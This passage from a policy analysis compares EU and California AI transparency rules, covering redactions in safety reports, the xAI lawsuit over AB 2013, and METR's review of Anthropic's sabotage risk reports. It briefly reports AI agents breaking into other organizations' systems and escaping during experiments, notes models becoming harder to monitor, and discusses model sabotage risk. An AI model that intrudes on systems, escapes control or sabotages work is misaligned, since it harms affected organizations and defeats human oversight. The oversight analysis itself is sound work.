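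The hypothetical virus filter stopped 188 of 200 attempts, and one trick was behind all 12 failures. Five random samples would include at least one of those failures only about 27% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, and 50 samples would raise the chance to about 97%. The samples matter most if the developer is careless or dishonest, because an honest developer would have described the trick anyway, as a limitation of the filter.

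Even the full versions sent to the AI Office may leave out information. A framework needs only a "high-level description" of most processes, so it can be vague without any redactions. The Model Report includes outside testers' reports only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow, so a restrictive contract could keep one out. The developer also writes the Model Report, so an unredacted copy may not include everything the company knew.

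### What the public receives

Under the Code, signatories publish a summarized version of their framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A company could not easily argue that publication is never necessary on the grounds that the AI Office already has the full text and can assess the risks itself. Under the same measure, publication "is not necessary" for a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment. This exemption would be pointless if companies never had to publish.

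The published summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards. The company can make "removals" to avoid undermining its safety or security measures or to protect "sensitive commercial information". The second ground is wider than California's. A launch date or a large customer's name could be commercially sensitive without being a trade secret under EU law.

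The company does not have to tell the public where it removed something, why, or what kind of information is missing, all of which SB 53 requires for redactions. In the virus filter example, the AI Office would learn about the failures, the trick and the filter's limitations. The company could tell the public that "our safeguards blocked most attempts" without disclosing that it had removed a sentence about a method that always works.

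The developers' earlier promise was in one way stricter than the Code. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others pledged to be open about their safety practices except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The Code lets developers remove sensitive commercial information without weighing how much the public needs it.

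California's SB 53 partly fills the gap. Anthropic uses one compliance framework for both California and the EU, so SB 53's rule that redactions be marked also covers the version Europeans read. A company could likewise use one document in both places to report on an individual model, because the Code does not say what form the summary must take. A long system card, such as the one for GPT-6 Astra, already describes test results and safeguards in far more detail than the Code requires. But if the card doubles as the European summary, readers cannot tell which parts of the Model Report were left out.

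Developers that haven't signed the Code must still assess and reduce systemic risks, but the Act doesn't require them to publish a summary of those risks. Meta, which hasn't signed, could comply with the Act without telling Europeans anything about the dangers of its models beyond what other laws require.

### Documents that stay in the company until someone asks

The Code's Transparency chapter has a separate form for basic facts about a model. Each entry shows whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. The developer fills in the form and keeps it up to date but does not file it.

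The form's entries on training compute and energy use are for the authorities, who see them only on request. National regulators must make their requests through the AI Office. A request should state its legal basis and purpose, and cover only what the authority needs. Companies building on the model get a shorter set of facts without a formal demand, such as its intended uses, its licence, the inputs it accepts and how to connect it to other software. The public has no right to any of the form, though the chapter encourages developers to consider publishing parts of it.

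Any EU official with a good enough reason can obtain the training compute figures for Europe's leading models, which outsiders can only estimate, but could not share them with the researchers who want them.

The safety chapter has its own list of documents that developers must keep ready, including detailed descriptions of the model's architecture and of each evaluation. Developers must retain these for at least 10 years after release, twice as long as SB 53 requires for redacted text. They need not keep the less formal record of how they made key safety decisions in one place, but the Code requires them to be able to assemble it if the AI Office asks.

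### The drafts and the lobbying

The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, made publication depend on whether it was necessary to assess and reduce systemic risk, and the final version of July 2025 kept this condition. The drafters had limited room to require publication because the Act requires companies to publish only a summary of training content, so any duty to publish safety information had to follow from the duty to manage risk.

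Companies still thought the Code made them reveal too much. When Google announced that it would sign, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, said that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back the development of models in Europe. Meta argued that the Code went far beyond the Act. The Code required companies to give officials the full text but let them remove anything commercially sensitive from the public summaries, so neither complaint can have been mainly about the summaries.

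In 2026 the debate turned to what officials may do with secrets once they have them. The Commission drafted a regulation on how it would test models and conduct cases that could lead to fines. CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, objected to much of the draft in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). In July the Commission adopted the final text, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which gave the association some of what it wanted.

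| Subject | April draft, as CCIA Europe described it | What CCIA Europe wanted | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's time to answer the Commission's preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
| Time to object before the Commission discloses information a company calls confidential | One week | Longer when there are many documents | One week |
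| Security at the outside experts who test models | Commission takes it into account | A strict requirement, and deletion of data afterward | Commission assesses it, and experts must maintain it and follow Article 78's rules on data |
| Company's logs of the Commission's tests | Commission can have them disabled and removed | No such power | Commission can have them disabled as far as confidentiality requires |

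In the last row, the usual roles are reversed, and the Commission wants to keep its own tests secret from the developer, presumably because a company that could see the questions could prepare its model for them. CCIA Europe replied that logs are a basic security measure and that the Act requires developers to protect their models against intruders. Both points are reasonable, and the adopted wording lets the Commission decide how much secrecy each test needs.

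CCIA Europe also objected to the Commission's discretion over whether secret documents need redacting before another company sees them. A company facing a fine has the right to see the evidence, which can include a rival's documents. For example, if the Commission accused one developer of weak safeguards and cited a rival's Model Report to show what good safeguards look like, the accused developer would get that report with the secrets redacted. The accused developer's outside lawyers and technical experts could normally read the full text, but only after promising not to share it with their client.

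For these cases the EU has a procedure for testing claims of secrecy, which SB 53 lacks. The Commission can make the rival justify its claim for each document or part of one, supply a version with clear redactions, and briefly describe every item it has removed. If the rival doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also reject a claim if the information isn't secret or if there is an overriding interest in disclosing it. The rival then has a week to object, after which the Commission can issue a decision with its reasons. It must wait at least a week after that decision before disclosing the information.

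This resembles what Hattingh wanted for the American laws, including the public-interest exception, but it exists to give the accused company a fair hearing and applies only once the Commission has opened a case that could lead to a fine. Nobody can use it to challenge a removal from a public summary.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The unit that evaluates models is small for the task. It had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

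The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the office as very cooperative before August. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, these included how companies stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside testers, how they respond to outside safety advice and how they monitor models after public release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close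 contact with them.

The AI Office is entitled to full Model Reports, which should cover security and outside testing. The Commission may have asked about both because it was writing to developers that hadn't signed the Code, or because it was checking reports it found thin. Virkkunen did not name the recipients.

The first big test came after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems during the summer. By October 9 the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). California's Attorney General later made a similar complaint about OpenAI's answers to his subpoenas. Whether the European documents were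 redacted or just too general is not public.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes how the Commission asked both companies in November for more information, including how many incidents there had been, which ones affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine. The Act also allows fines for incomplete or misleading answers, so an unjustified redaction in a reply to the Commission could cost a company more than one in a public report.

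The companies may be able to resist disclosure because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, under a clause reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*. Lawyers told Constantin that this excludes the testing from the Act. OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models when they escaped, so the company could argue that the Commission has no right to the details. The counterargument is that a released model's documentation has to cover how the developer trained and tested it, and that signatories promised in the Code to manage risks from development onward. If the companies' reading wins, the AI Office's right to unredacted reports would not cover the period before release, when some of the worst accidents happen.

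Having the full report also does not show that its claims are accurate. In an open letter quoted by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others urge EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power, test results and the like, because the most demanding duties depend on the developers' own declarations. The Commission can legally test a model itself or through outside experts, and the July regulation lets it demand any level of access that the company's own employees have, including access to source code and weights.

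None of the subjects the Commission has announced concerns what companies remove from their public summaries. Anyone who suspects an improper removal can use the complaint tool the AI Office launched in August, and staff can use a separate whistleblower tool. Suppose the developer from the New York and Illinois example also leaves its threshold for adding biological safeguards out of its European summary. A biologist would at least see a marked gap in New York, but might not know there was anything to complain about in the EU. An EU official could find the threshold in the AI Office's own copy without a subpoena, because the Code requires frameworks to describe and justify their risk tiers.

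If the biologist complained, the official would have a good case that the threshold is neither a security detail nor commercially sensitive. Forcing the company to publish it would be harder. The Code is voluntary and the Act doesn't require a public summary of risks, so the Commission would have to argue that hiding the threshold made the company's management of the risk inadequate under Article 55. Until the Commission won that argument, Article 78 would probably stop the official from telling her the threshold.

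## Training-data summaries in the EU and California, and xAI's lawsuit

The AI Act itself requires developers to publish only one document about their general-purpose models, a summary of the training content. California's AB 2013, a 2024 law, imposes a similar duty. Neither law has a clause that lets developers redact trade secrets. The European Commission dealt with this by asking questions that companies can mostly answer without revealing trade secrets. California's legislators required a "high-level summary" without defining the term. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued the state three days before the duty took effect.

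### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model, not only those whose models carry systemic risk, to publish a summary of its training data. The summary must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow a template from the AI Office. Under Recital 107, it should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and should help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest enforce their rights, with due regard for trade secrets. In practice, a developer has to mention every kind of source but need not describe any of them in much detail.

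The Commission published the template in July 2025. How much it asks for depends on where the data came from.

| Subject | What the developer publishes | What it can keep to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens (pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion | The actual amount |
| Public datasets | The name of each one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind, and a general description of the rest | The smaller datasets and the weight it gave to each |
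| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licenses, and for which media | The licensors' names and the terms |
| Other private datasets | The names of those already publicly known, and a general description of the rest | The identity of the unknown ones |
| Scraped websites | Its crawlers' names and behavior, the collection period, the kinds of sites, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains |
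| User data | Whether it trained on users' interactions, and from which services | How much it used and how it chose |
| Synthetic data | Whether it used any, and which commercially available models produced it | The method and the amount |
| Processing | General measures for respecting copyright opt-outs and removing illegal content | The filters themselves |

The size ranges reveal very little that a rival would want to know. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom, and a company that trained on 11 trillion tokens reports the same range as one that trained on 100 trillion.

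The list of domains is the most revealing item. A large developer must name the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by amount of content, so one that scraped 4 million would list 400,000. A small or medium-sized company lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, so it would list 1,000. A newspaper will probably appear on the list, but an illustrator's small portfolio site probably won't, even if the developer scraped it. The cutoff also benefits developers, since an obscure source that competitors have overlooked is likely to be in the unpublished 90%.

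The template requires little more than a yes or no about licensed data, so a summary doesn't show whether a developer has one license or fifty. This lack of detail mainly hurts researchers who want to know what the model was trained on. Copyright holders are less affected, because a publisher that sold a license already knows about it. Developers also avoid the problem that Martinez found in SB 53, where a company may have to choose between breaking a supplier's confidentiality agreement and breaking the law.

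Hugging Face filled in the template for its small open model SmolLM3. This was easy because most of the model's sources were public datasets that the company could name and link. Developers of closed models have more to keep confidential, and many also have more time. The duty already applies to models released on the European market on or after August 2, 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to summarize older ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

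The AI Office supervises the summaries, but under recital 108 it does not check the training data work by work for copyright problems. Routine supervision would therefore be unlikely to catch a developer that left an embarrassing domain off its list. The Commission could ask for the full list during an investigation, but would have to keep it confidential under the same rules that protect other information from developers.

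### California's AB 2013

Governor Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, a year before SB 53, and both took effect on January 1, 2026. AB 2013 is much broader in one sense, since it applies to anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, free or paid, and has no minimum size. It covers systems released since January 1, 2022.

Developers must post a summary of their datasets that covers 12 topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists in an extract from the main court ruling. The topics include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the kinds of data, how the data serves the system's purpose, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. Developers must also disclose any cleaning or processing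 and the reasons for it.

AB 2013 exempts systems that serve only security, aircraft operation or national defense, but it has no exemption for trade secrets. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) contrasts it with SB 53, whose redaction clause the paper calls a "safety valve". AB 2013 protects trade secrets only through the vagueness of the term "high-level summary" and by letting developers give the number of data points as a range.

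Taken literally, "sources or owners of the datasets" requires more than the European template, which lets a developer leave out licensors and most domains. Companies have not read it that way. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's posting covers its systems together, dates the start of data collection to around 2018, and sorts the data into broad groups, such as public material, partners' data, contributions from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. xAI posted a similar list of broad groups. Anthropic has also published a summary, and Sokhansanj finds OpenAI's more general.

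An illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's model Grok was trained on her drawings can therefore get at most a type of source and a period to look into. Europe's template gives her a list of domains to search, though her own site is unlikely to be on it.

AB 2013 has no redaction clause, so it gives developers no right to withhold a secret and, perhaps unintentionally, no duty to mark what they leave out. SB 53 lets developers withhold a secret but requires them to mark the omission and give a reason. Under AB 2013, a company that wants to protect a source can write "third-party data", and a reader can't tell whether that covers one supplier or two hundred.

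The law has no penalty of its own either. Sokhansanj expects the Attorney General to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, the statute Bonta later used against OpenAI. Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor compliance. When Sokhansanj wrote in January, however, the Attorney General had not issued guidance or taken action against anyone.

Training data also bears on catastrophic risk. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by a policy group that supports the law, argues that removing certain material from the training data is probably the best safeguard against models helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Without disclosure, outsiders can't tell whether a company has done this. AB 2013's question about data cleaning might reveal it in general terms, but xAI regards its cleaning methods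 as a trade secret.

### What xAI says is secret

xAI filed its complaint on December 29, 2025, and called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The next day it posted its own limited summary, which it described as revealing no secrets. It asked the court to suspend the law while the case went on.

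*Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) gives the fullest statement of xAI's argument. xAI claims three kinds of trade secret: the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and the methods it uses to clean them. It argues that a model is only as good as its data, so a rival that learned of a source would go and get it. For example, xAI says many developers take court opinions from the courts' own websites, but one that also uses the legal site Justia or the Government Publishing Office may get distinct material and train a better model. xAI says it protects its secrets with measures including confidentiality agreements, access limited by role and time, and simulated break-ins.

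Those precautions bear on the protection element of a trade secret, but xAI had trouble with the other elements. Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on March 4, 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had relied on abstractions and hypotheticals and had not shown that its own datasets qualified. Ninth Circuit precedent requires a company to identify a trade secret precisely enough to separate it from what the field already knows. xAI acknowledged in its complaint that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use", and it never alleged that its datasets were unique, that they were much larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

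xAI had a way around this. Courts often read confidential material under seal, and the motion itself cites a protective order covering training data in a lawsuit against OpenAI. If xAI returns with a sealed list of sources, Bernal would become the first outsider to compare an AI developer's claim of secrecy under these disclosure laws with the information behind it.

MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026) reports that Bonta's lawyers argued AB 2013 does not require companies to disclose trade secrets. But the state would not rule out enforcing the law against xAI over its limited summary. Bernal held that this refusal gave xAI a credible fear of enforcement and therefore standing to sue, the only point xAI won. Sokhansanj points out that the state could weaken xAI's case considerably by accepting the summaries OpenAI and Anthropic have posted. xAI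 would then have to explain why the same level of detail would harm it more than it harms them.

EU disclosure rules may also weaken xAI's claim. xAI released Grok 4 Fast in September 2025, and if that counts as a new model on the European market, the company must publish the top 10% of the domains it scraped. Once published, those domains would no longer be secret in California.

### Takings: pesticides, cigarettes and drug prices

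Trade secrets have counted as property protected by the Fifth Amendment since *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 pesticide case, but what counts as taking one is less settled. xAI's more ambitious argument is that forced publication is always a taking, because a trade secret consists of the right to keep others out and publication ends that right. Its fallback argument relies on the three-factor test from *Penn Central* (1978), under which a court considers how much economic value the owner lost, whether the government upset the owner's "reasonable investment-backed expectations", and what kind of government action it was.

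In *Monsanto* the second factor decided the case, and the company's expectations depended on when it had given its data to the Environmental Protection Agency:

- Before October 1972 no statute promised secrecy, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it.
- From then until September 1978 the law let companies mark trade secrets and promised to protect them, so disclosure of that data could be a taking.
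- Afterward the law told companies in advance how the agency could use and disclose what they submitted, and a company that applied anyway had accepted those terms.

Even for the middle period, the Court left the statute in force and sent Monsanto to existing remedies, beginning with arbitration over the value of the data (Musser, 2026, *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*).

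Nobody promised xAI secrecy in this way, so the company relies on ordinary trade secret law. It began building models in early 2023, AB 2013 first appeared in the legislature in January 2024, and xAI argues that it had no reason to expect the state to destroy its secrets. The law reaches back to 2022, which helps this argument, as Sokhansanj also notes. But the *Monsanto* sequence divides xAI's models into two groups. Grok-1 and Grok-2 came out before Newsom signed the law, and Grok-3 and Grok-4 came out afterward, when the company knew the rule. Its best claim therefore concerns its oldest models, whose secrets should be worth the least. This division is imperfect, because developers can reuse old datasets in new models, and a good source from 2023 may still be valuable.

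The precedent that helps xAI most is *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a 2002 First Circuit decision. A Massachusetts law required cigarette makers to report their ingredients and let the state publish them if this "could reduce risks to public health". The court struck the law down. Musser calls this the only decision that has invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets. The two judges in the majority disagreed about why the law was invalid. One thought publication destroyed the property completely, which is a taking in itself. The other would have applied that rule only to land but thought the law failed the *Penn Central* test. xAI cites the case only for its fallback argument, and quotes the court's view that a state needs more than a possible benefit before it destroys a valuable secret.

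The tobacco case differs from xAI's in two ways that weaken xAI's argument. Massachusetts sought to make companies disclose the ingredients themselves, whereas AB 2013 requires a high-level summary. The court also relied on a long American tradition of letting tobacco companies keep their recipes secret, and AI has no such tradition. In 2020, for example, OpenAI published the names of the datasets behind GPT-3 and the share of each in the training mix.

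The precedent that hurts xAI most is *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), a Ninth Circuit decision that binds Bernal. It concerns an Oregon law that makes drug manufacturers report costs, revenues and prices to the state. Oregon publishes what it receives but withholds trade secrets unless it finds that the public interest requires disclosure. According to a summary on the property law blog inversecondemnation, the state had never published a trade secret when the drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, challenged the law. The district court ruled for PhRMA, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in August 2025, with one of the three judges dissenting in part.

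PhRMA asked the Supreme Court to take the case. According to PhRMA (2026), which has an obvious interest in making the ruling sound extreme, the Ninth Circuit held that drug manufacturers have no investment-backed expectation of secrecy and so can never bring a takings claim. xAI evidently also saw the ruling as a danger, since it filed its own *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026).

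xAI argues that its case differs from the one over Oregon's law, which has officials weigh the public need before they release a trade secret. AB 2013 has no such step and gives companies no way to designate anything as confidential. This is a fair point, but an Oregon official could still decide, after weighing the public need, to publish a real secret, which would be a serious intrusion. Under AB 2013, developers decide for themselves how much to write, and so far none appears to have written anything that a competitor could use.

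### Compelled speech

xAI's other main argument is that the state is forcing it to speak. American courts protect the right to stay silent much as they protect the right to talk, but they protect it less when a company is giving customers facts about a product. The outcome depends largely on which of three standards applies.

| Standard | What California has to show | Who wants it |
|---|---|---|
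| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a rule fitted tightly to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, by means no more extensive than necessary | Judge Bernal applied it |
| Lenient review, from *Zauderer* | A factual and uncontroversial disclosure that does not burden the company unduly | California and its supporters |

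xAI compares AB 2013 to laws that courts have stopped, including a Californian one that made social media companies report on their content moderation. It also accuses the state of favoring certain viewpoints, because the legislative record mentions data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal found that the phrase came from a labor federation's arguments for the bill, and that nothing in the statute was aimed at what models say.

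Bernal started from the Oregon case, in which the Ninth Circuit distinguished reports that a company sends to the government from disclosures it must make directly to the public. The court treats public disclosures more strictly unless they are commercial speech. AB 2013 requires public disclosure, but Bernal thought this was probably commercial speech because it tells people about a product they may use. Someone who wants medical answers, for instance, could reasonably ask whether the developer trained the model on medical data. He was tempted to apply the lenient standard but noted that the Supreme Court has seldom used it outside misleading advertising.

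Under the intermediate standard, the judge found that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning but not the likelihood that an injunction requires. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from a dataset summary. A fuller record might still show that the summaries help consumers little, or that the law demands more than it needs to. He also rejected the claim that the law is too vague to follow, noting that xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint.

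California argues that the summaries are too general to expose a secret but detailed enough to help consumers choose. xAI argues that they are worthless to consumers but extremely valuable to rivals. Each side's two claims are in tension, but xAI's are easier to reconcile because a competitor's engineers can use a list of sources in ways a customer can't. That explanation works only if the law requires such a list, and the summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that it doesn't. If California insists on more detail, its consumer argument gets stronger but its defense against the takings claim gets weaker.

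### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in March 2026. Its opening brief called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. In its reply it added that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about what to collect. California answered that xAI had still not named a single trade secret it would have to publish. The judges heard the case on November 18, and one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end.

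The court had not ruled by November 28. Bernal has paused the case in his own court until it does, and AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law, so even a defeat for xAI would leave its constitutional claims undecided.

Other groups have joined because a broad ruling could affect SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that the legal advocacy group LASST organized a brief supporting California, which nearly 30 organizations and individuals signed. LASST's lawyer, Ben Rashkovich, thinks the state will probably win, and a spokesperson for ARI called xAI's chances "probably pretty low". The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for a relaxed standard for any law that gives the public accurate information about commercial products.

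The speech claim threatens the frontier laws more than the takings claim does, because their redaction clauses don't address it. Letting developers remove trade secrets prevents most takings claims, but it doesn't help a company that objects to speaking at all, and the duty to justify each redaction requires the company to say more. SB 53 may be even more exposed to the speech claim than AB 2013. AB 2013 requires a list of data sources, which is plainly factual. SB 53 requires a framework for catastrophic risk, which includes the company's judgments on a disputed subject and so looks more like the content moderation reports that the Ninth Circuit objected to.

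The same court's recent ruling on California's climate reporting rules fits this worry. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. If the Oregon distinction holds, the confidential summaries of internal risks that developers send to California's emergency office would be safer because they go to the government.

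### Does a redaction clause invite the next lawsuit?

In September 2025, before xAI sued, Hattingh warned that generous redaction clauses could give companies grounds to fight later laws. The warning rests on *Monsanto*, which made expectations decisive. The tobacco case strengthens the argument, because if judges can infer an expectation from a tradition of leaving an industry alone, they could infer one more easily from a statute that expressly permits redaction.

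xAI's motion gives this some support. The company cites AB 2013's three exemptions, including the one for aircraft, as proof that California knows the information is valuable. Lawyers who can make something of an exemption for aircraft software would surely make more of a clause about trade secrets. Yet xAI does not list SB 53 among its authorities, though Newsom had signed it less than four months earlier. It got its expectation from general trade secret law, which would exist if no AI statute had ever mentioned redaction. So the clauses would add weight to an argument that companies already have.

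The added weight also lasts only a limited time. If California ordered developers in 2028 to publish the test score at which they would delay a release, even if it was a trade secret, a company that had redacted its 2026 score under SB 53 could claim that it had relied on the old rule. It could hardly claim that for a score it set in 2029. Developers replace their best models within months, so the protected information would soon be mostly of historical interest. Legislators could also avoid the dispute by applying the new duty only to future models. AB 2013 applied to models that had already been released, which is part of why it was challenged in court.

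In California, the Oregon decision seems to leave companies little room for a takings claim based on their expectations, unless the Supreme Court intervenes. New York and Illinois are in other circuits, where judges are free to follow the tobacco case instead, so Hattingh's warning matters more there. He was less worried about compelled speech, which he thought states could manage by requiring only factual, non-ideological disclosures related to safety. So far, though, the speech claim has come closer to succeeding than the takings claim.

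Hattingh proposes the public-interest exception, which would put companies on notice from the start. Musser suggests two other remedies. The law could leave out any promise of secrecy for information that companies submit to the government, as it did for Monsanto's later data, although some scholars think a state can't make a license depend on giving up property. Or it could give companies a way to seek compensation. The pesticide law survived with an arbitration process for this, while the Massachusetts tobacco law, which offered no compensation, was struck down entirely.

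With arbitration, the parties would dispute how much a withheld test method was worth instead of whether the public may read it. The amount might be high, since a good training method could be worth far more than a state would want to pay for one paragraph of a safety report. None of the three state frontier laws provides for arbitration, and a developer that objected to a stricter rule would have to ask a court to block it, as xAI did.

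## Anthropic's sabotage risk reports and METR's check of the redactions

xAI has not yet shown a judge the secrets it wants to protect, and no American official is known to have compared a redacted AI safety report with its full text. METR, the independent evaluator, has made that comparison for Anthropic. The company published reports on the risk of sabotage by its models in October 2025 and February 2026. It issued both under its own policies, not because a law required them, but it let METR read the full text of each and publish a verdict on the redactions.

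Anthropic uses "sabotage" to mean harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Both times, Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and METR agreed, with reservations about some of the evidence.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), on Claude Opus 4, describes itself as practice for a duty that would apply under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy if a model passed a capability threshold that none had then reached. By the time it released Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had promised a report for every new frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the Opus 4.6 report on February 10, 2026, according to the change log in the model's system card. SB 53 was in force by then, but because the report was voluntary, Anthropic was probably free to choose how to mark and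 explain its redactions.

### The four criteria

Anthropic asked METR to judge the pilot redactions on four criteria, and METR used the same ones in 2026. They appear in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025):

- Scope: what kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- Justification: does METR agree with the reasons that Anthropic gave the public?
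- Balance: do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
- Materiality: does any redaction bear on a point where METR disagrees with the report?

SB 53 has no equivalent of the last two, so METR could object to a redaction that the statute would allow if it judged the public's need to be greater. But METR's test is easier to pass in one respect, because a redaction can be somewhat wider than necessary and still strike a reasonable balance.

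The materiality criterion mentions only disagreements, which is oddly narrow because readers depend most on redacted evidence when it leads a reviewer to accept a claim. In practice, METR read the criterion more broadly and considered whether the redacted text affected its assessment at all.

### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

On August 20, 2025, Anthropic sent a small team at METR the draft report, including the passages it planned to cut and their planned replacements, so METR could compare the two versions two months before publication. Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team also commented on the redactions. The company's technical employees more broadly had access to the full text, which is a modest safeguard against a bad redaction. METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report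 and that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage.

METR found the redactions relatively small. Anthropic had removed technical details about how it filters training data, how it trains its models, how they differ from one generation to the next, and how far its internal research had progressed. Anthropic (2025) marked the cuts with short notes in the text. One list of reasons to think a risk is small, for example, ends with "One additional weak mitigating factor has been redacted." METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, which readers could not have checked from the public version alone.

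Anthropic said it redacted text that would have directly increased the risk of misuse or revealed commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". METR agreed that all the redacted text fell into these categories, and that the details would plausibly have helped competitors.

Anthropic stated these reasons once, at the front of the report, for all the redactions. A reader who learns that a weak mitigating factor was redacted therefore can't tell whether Anthropic withheld it because it could help criminals or because it could help competitors. SB 53 arguably requires a separate explanation for each redaction. The commercial reason is also broader than the statute's ground for redacting trade secrets.

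METR thought the redactions were reasonable on balance. Its impression was that publishing the redacted details would have helped little with transparency or safety, or would have caused harm.

### The redactions that METR found material

Part of Anthropic's case for Opus 4 was that it resembled the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which people had used very widely without any sign of serious attempts at sabotage. The smaller the difference between the two models, the more that record counts as evidence about Opus 4. Anthropic gave METR a rough estimate of the difference as an increase in effective compute, which is the amount of computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without improving its algorithms. If a company doubles the number of operations and also finds a method that needs a third as many operations for the same performance, effective compute rises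 sixfold.

METR considered the information important enough to recommend publishing a summary. It recommended the same for the differences between Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, because Anthropic wanted its conclusion to cover both models. These were the only redactions METR found material to its assessment, but it thought Anthropic was right to withhold the details.

The resulting summary gives little detail. Anthropic describes Opus 4 as different from Sonnet 3.7 "to a moderate degree in several ways" and says that the private version includes a coarse estimate of the scale-up, which the public version omits. It calls Opus 4.1 a "moderate improvement" on Opus 4 and notes that it has redacted further details. Readers can tell what kind of evidence exists but must rely on METR's assessment of its strength.

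Anthropic lists circumstances that would cast doubt on applying its conclusion to a newer model. One is a gain in pretraining, the main stage of training, equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute. Anthropic's answer on this point is where it notes that details about Opus 4.1 are redacted, so the public knows the limit but not how close Opus 4.1 came to it. Anthropic could have published a broad range, such as "less than double", which would have shown how much room was left without revealing much to a rival. METR's view that more disclosure would bring little benefit is hardest to accept here, because METR relied on redacted information when it agreed that the report covered Opus 4.1.

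METR's access was also limited. Anthropic first sent METR a little information about how it had calculated the scale-up. Anthropic later explained how it had estimated the contribution of better methods, and whether the model's final score on a programming test matched a projection made early in one stage of training. METR still could not directly verify the estimate, so it could confirm that the redacted text supported the public claim but not that the redacted text was accurate.

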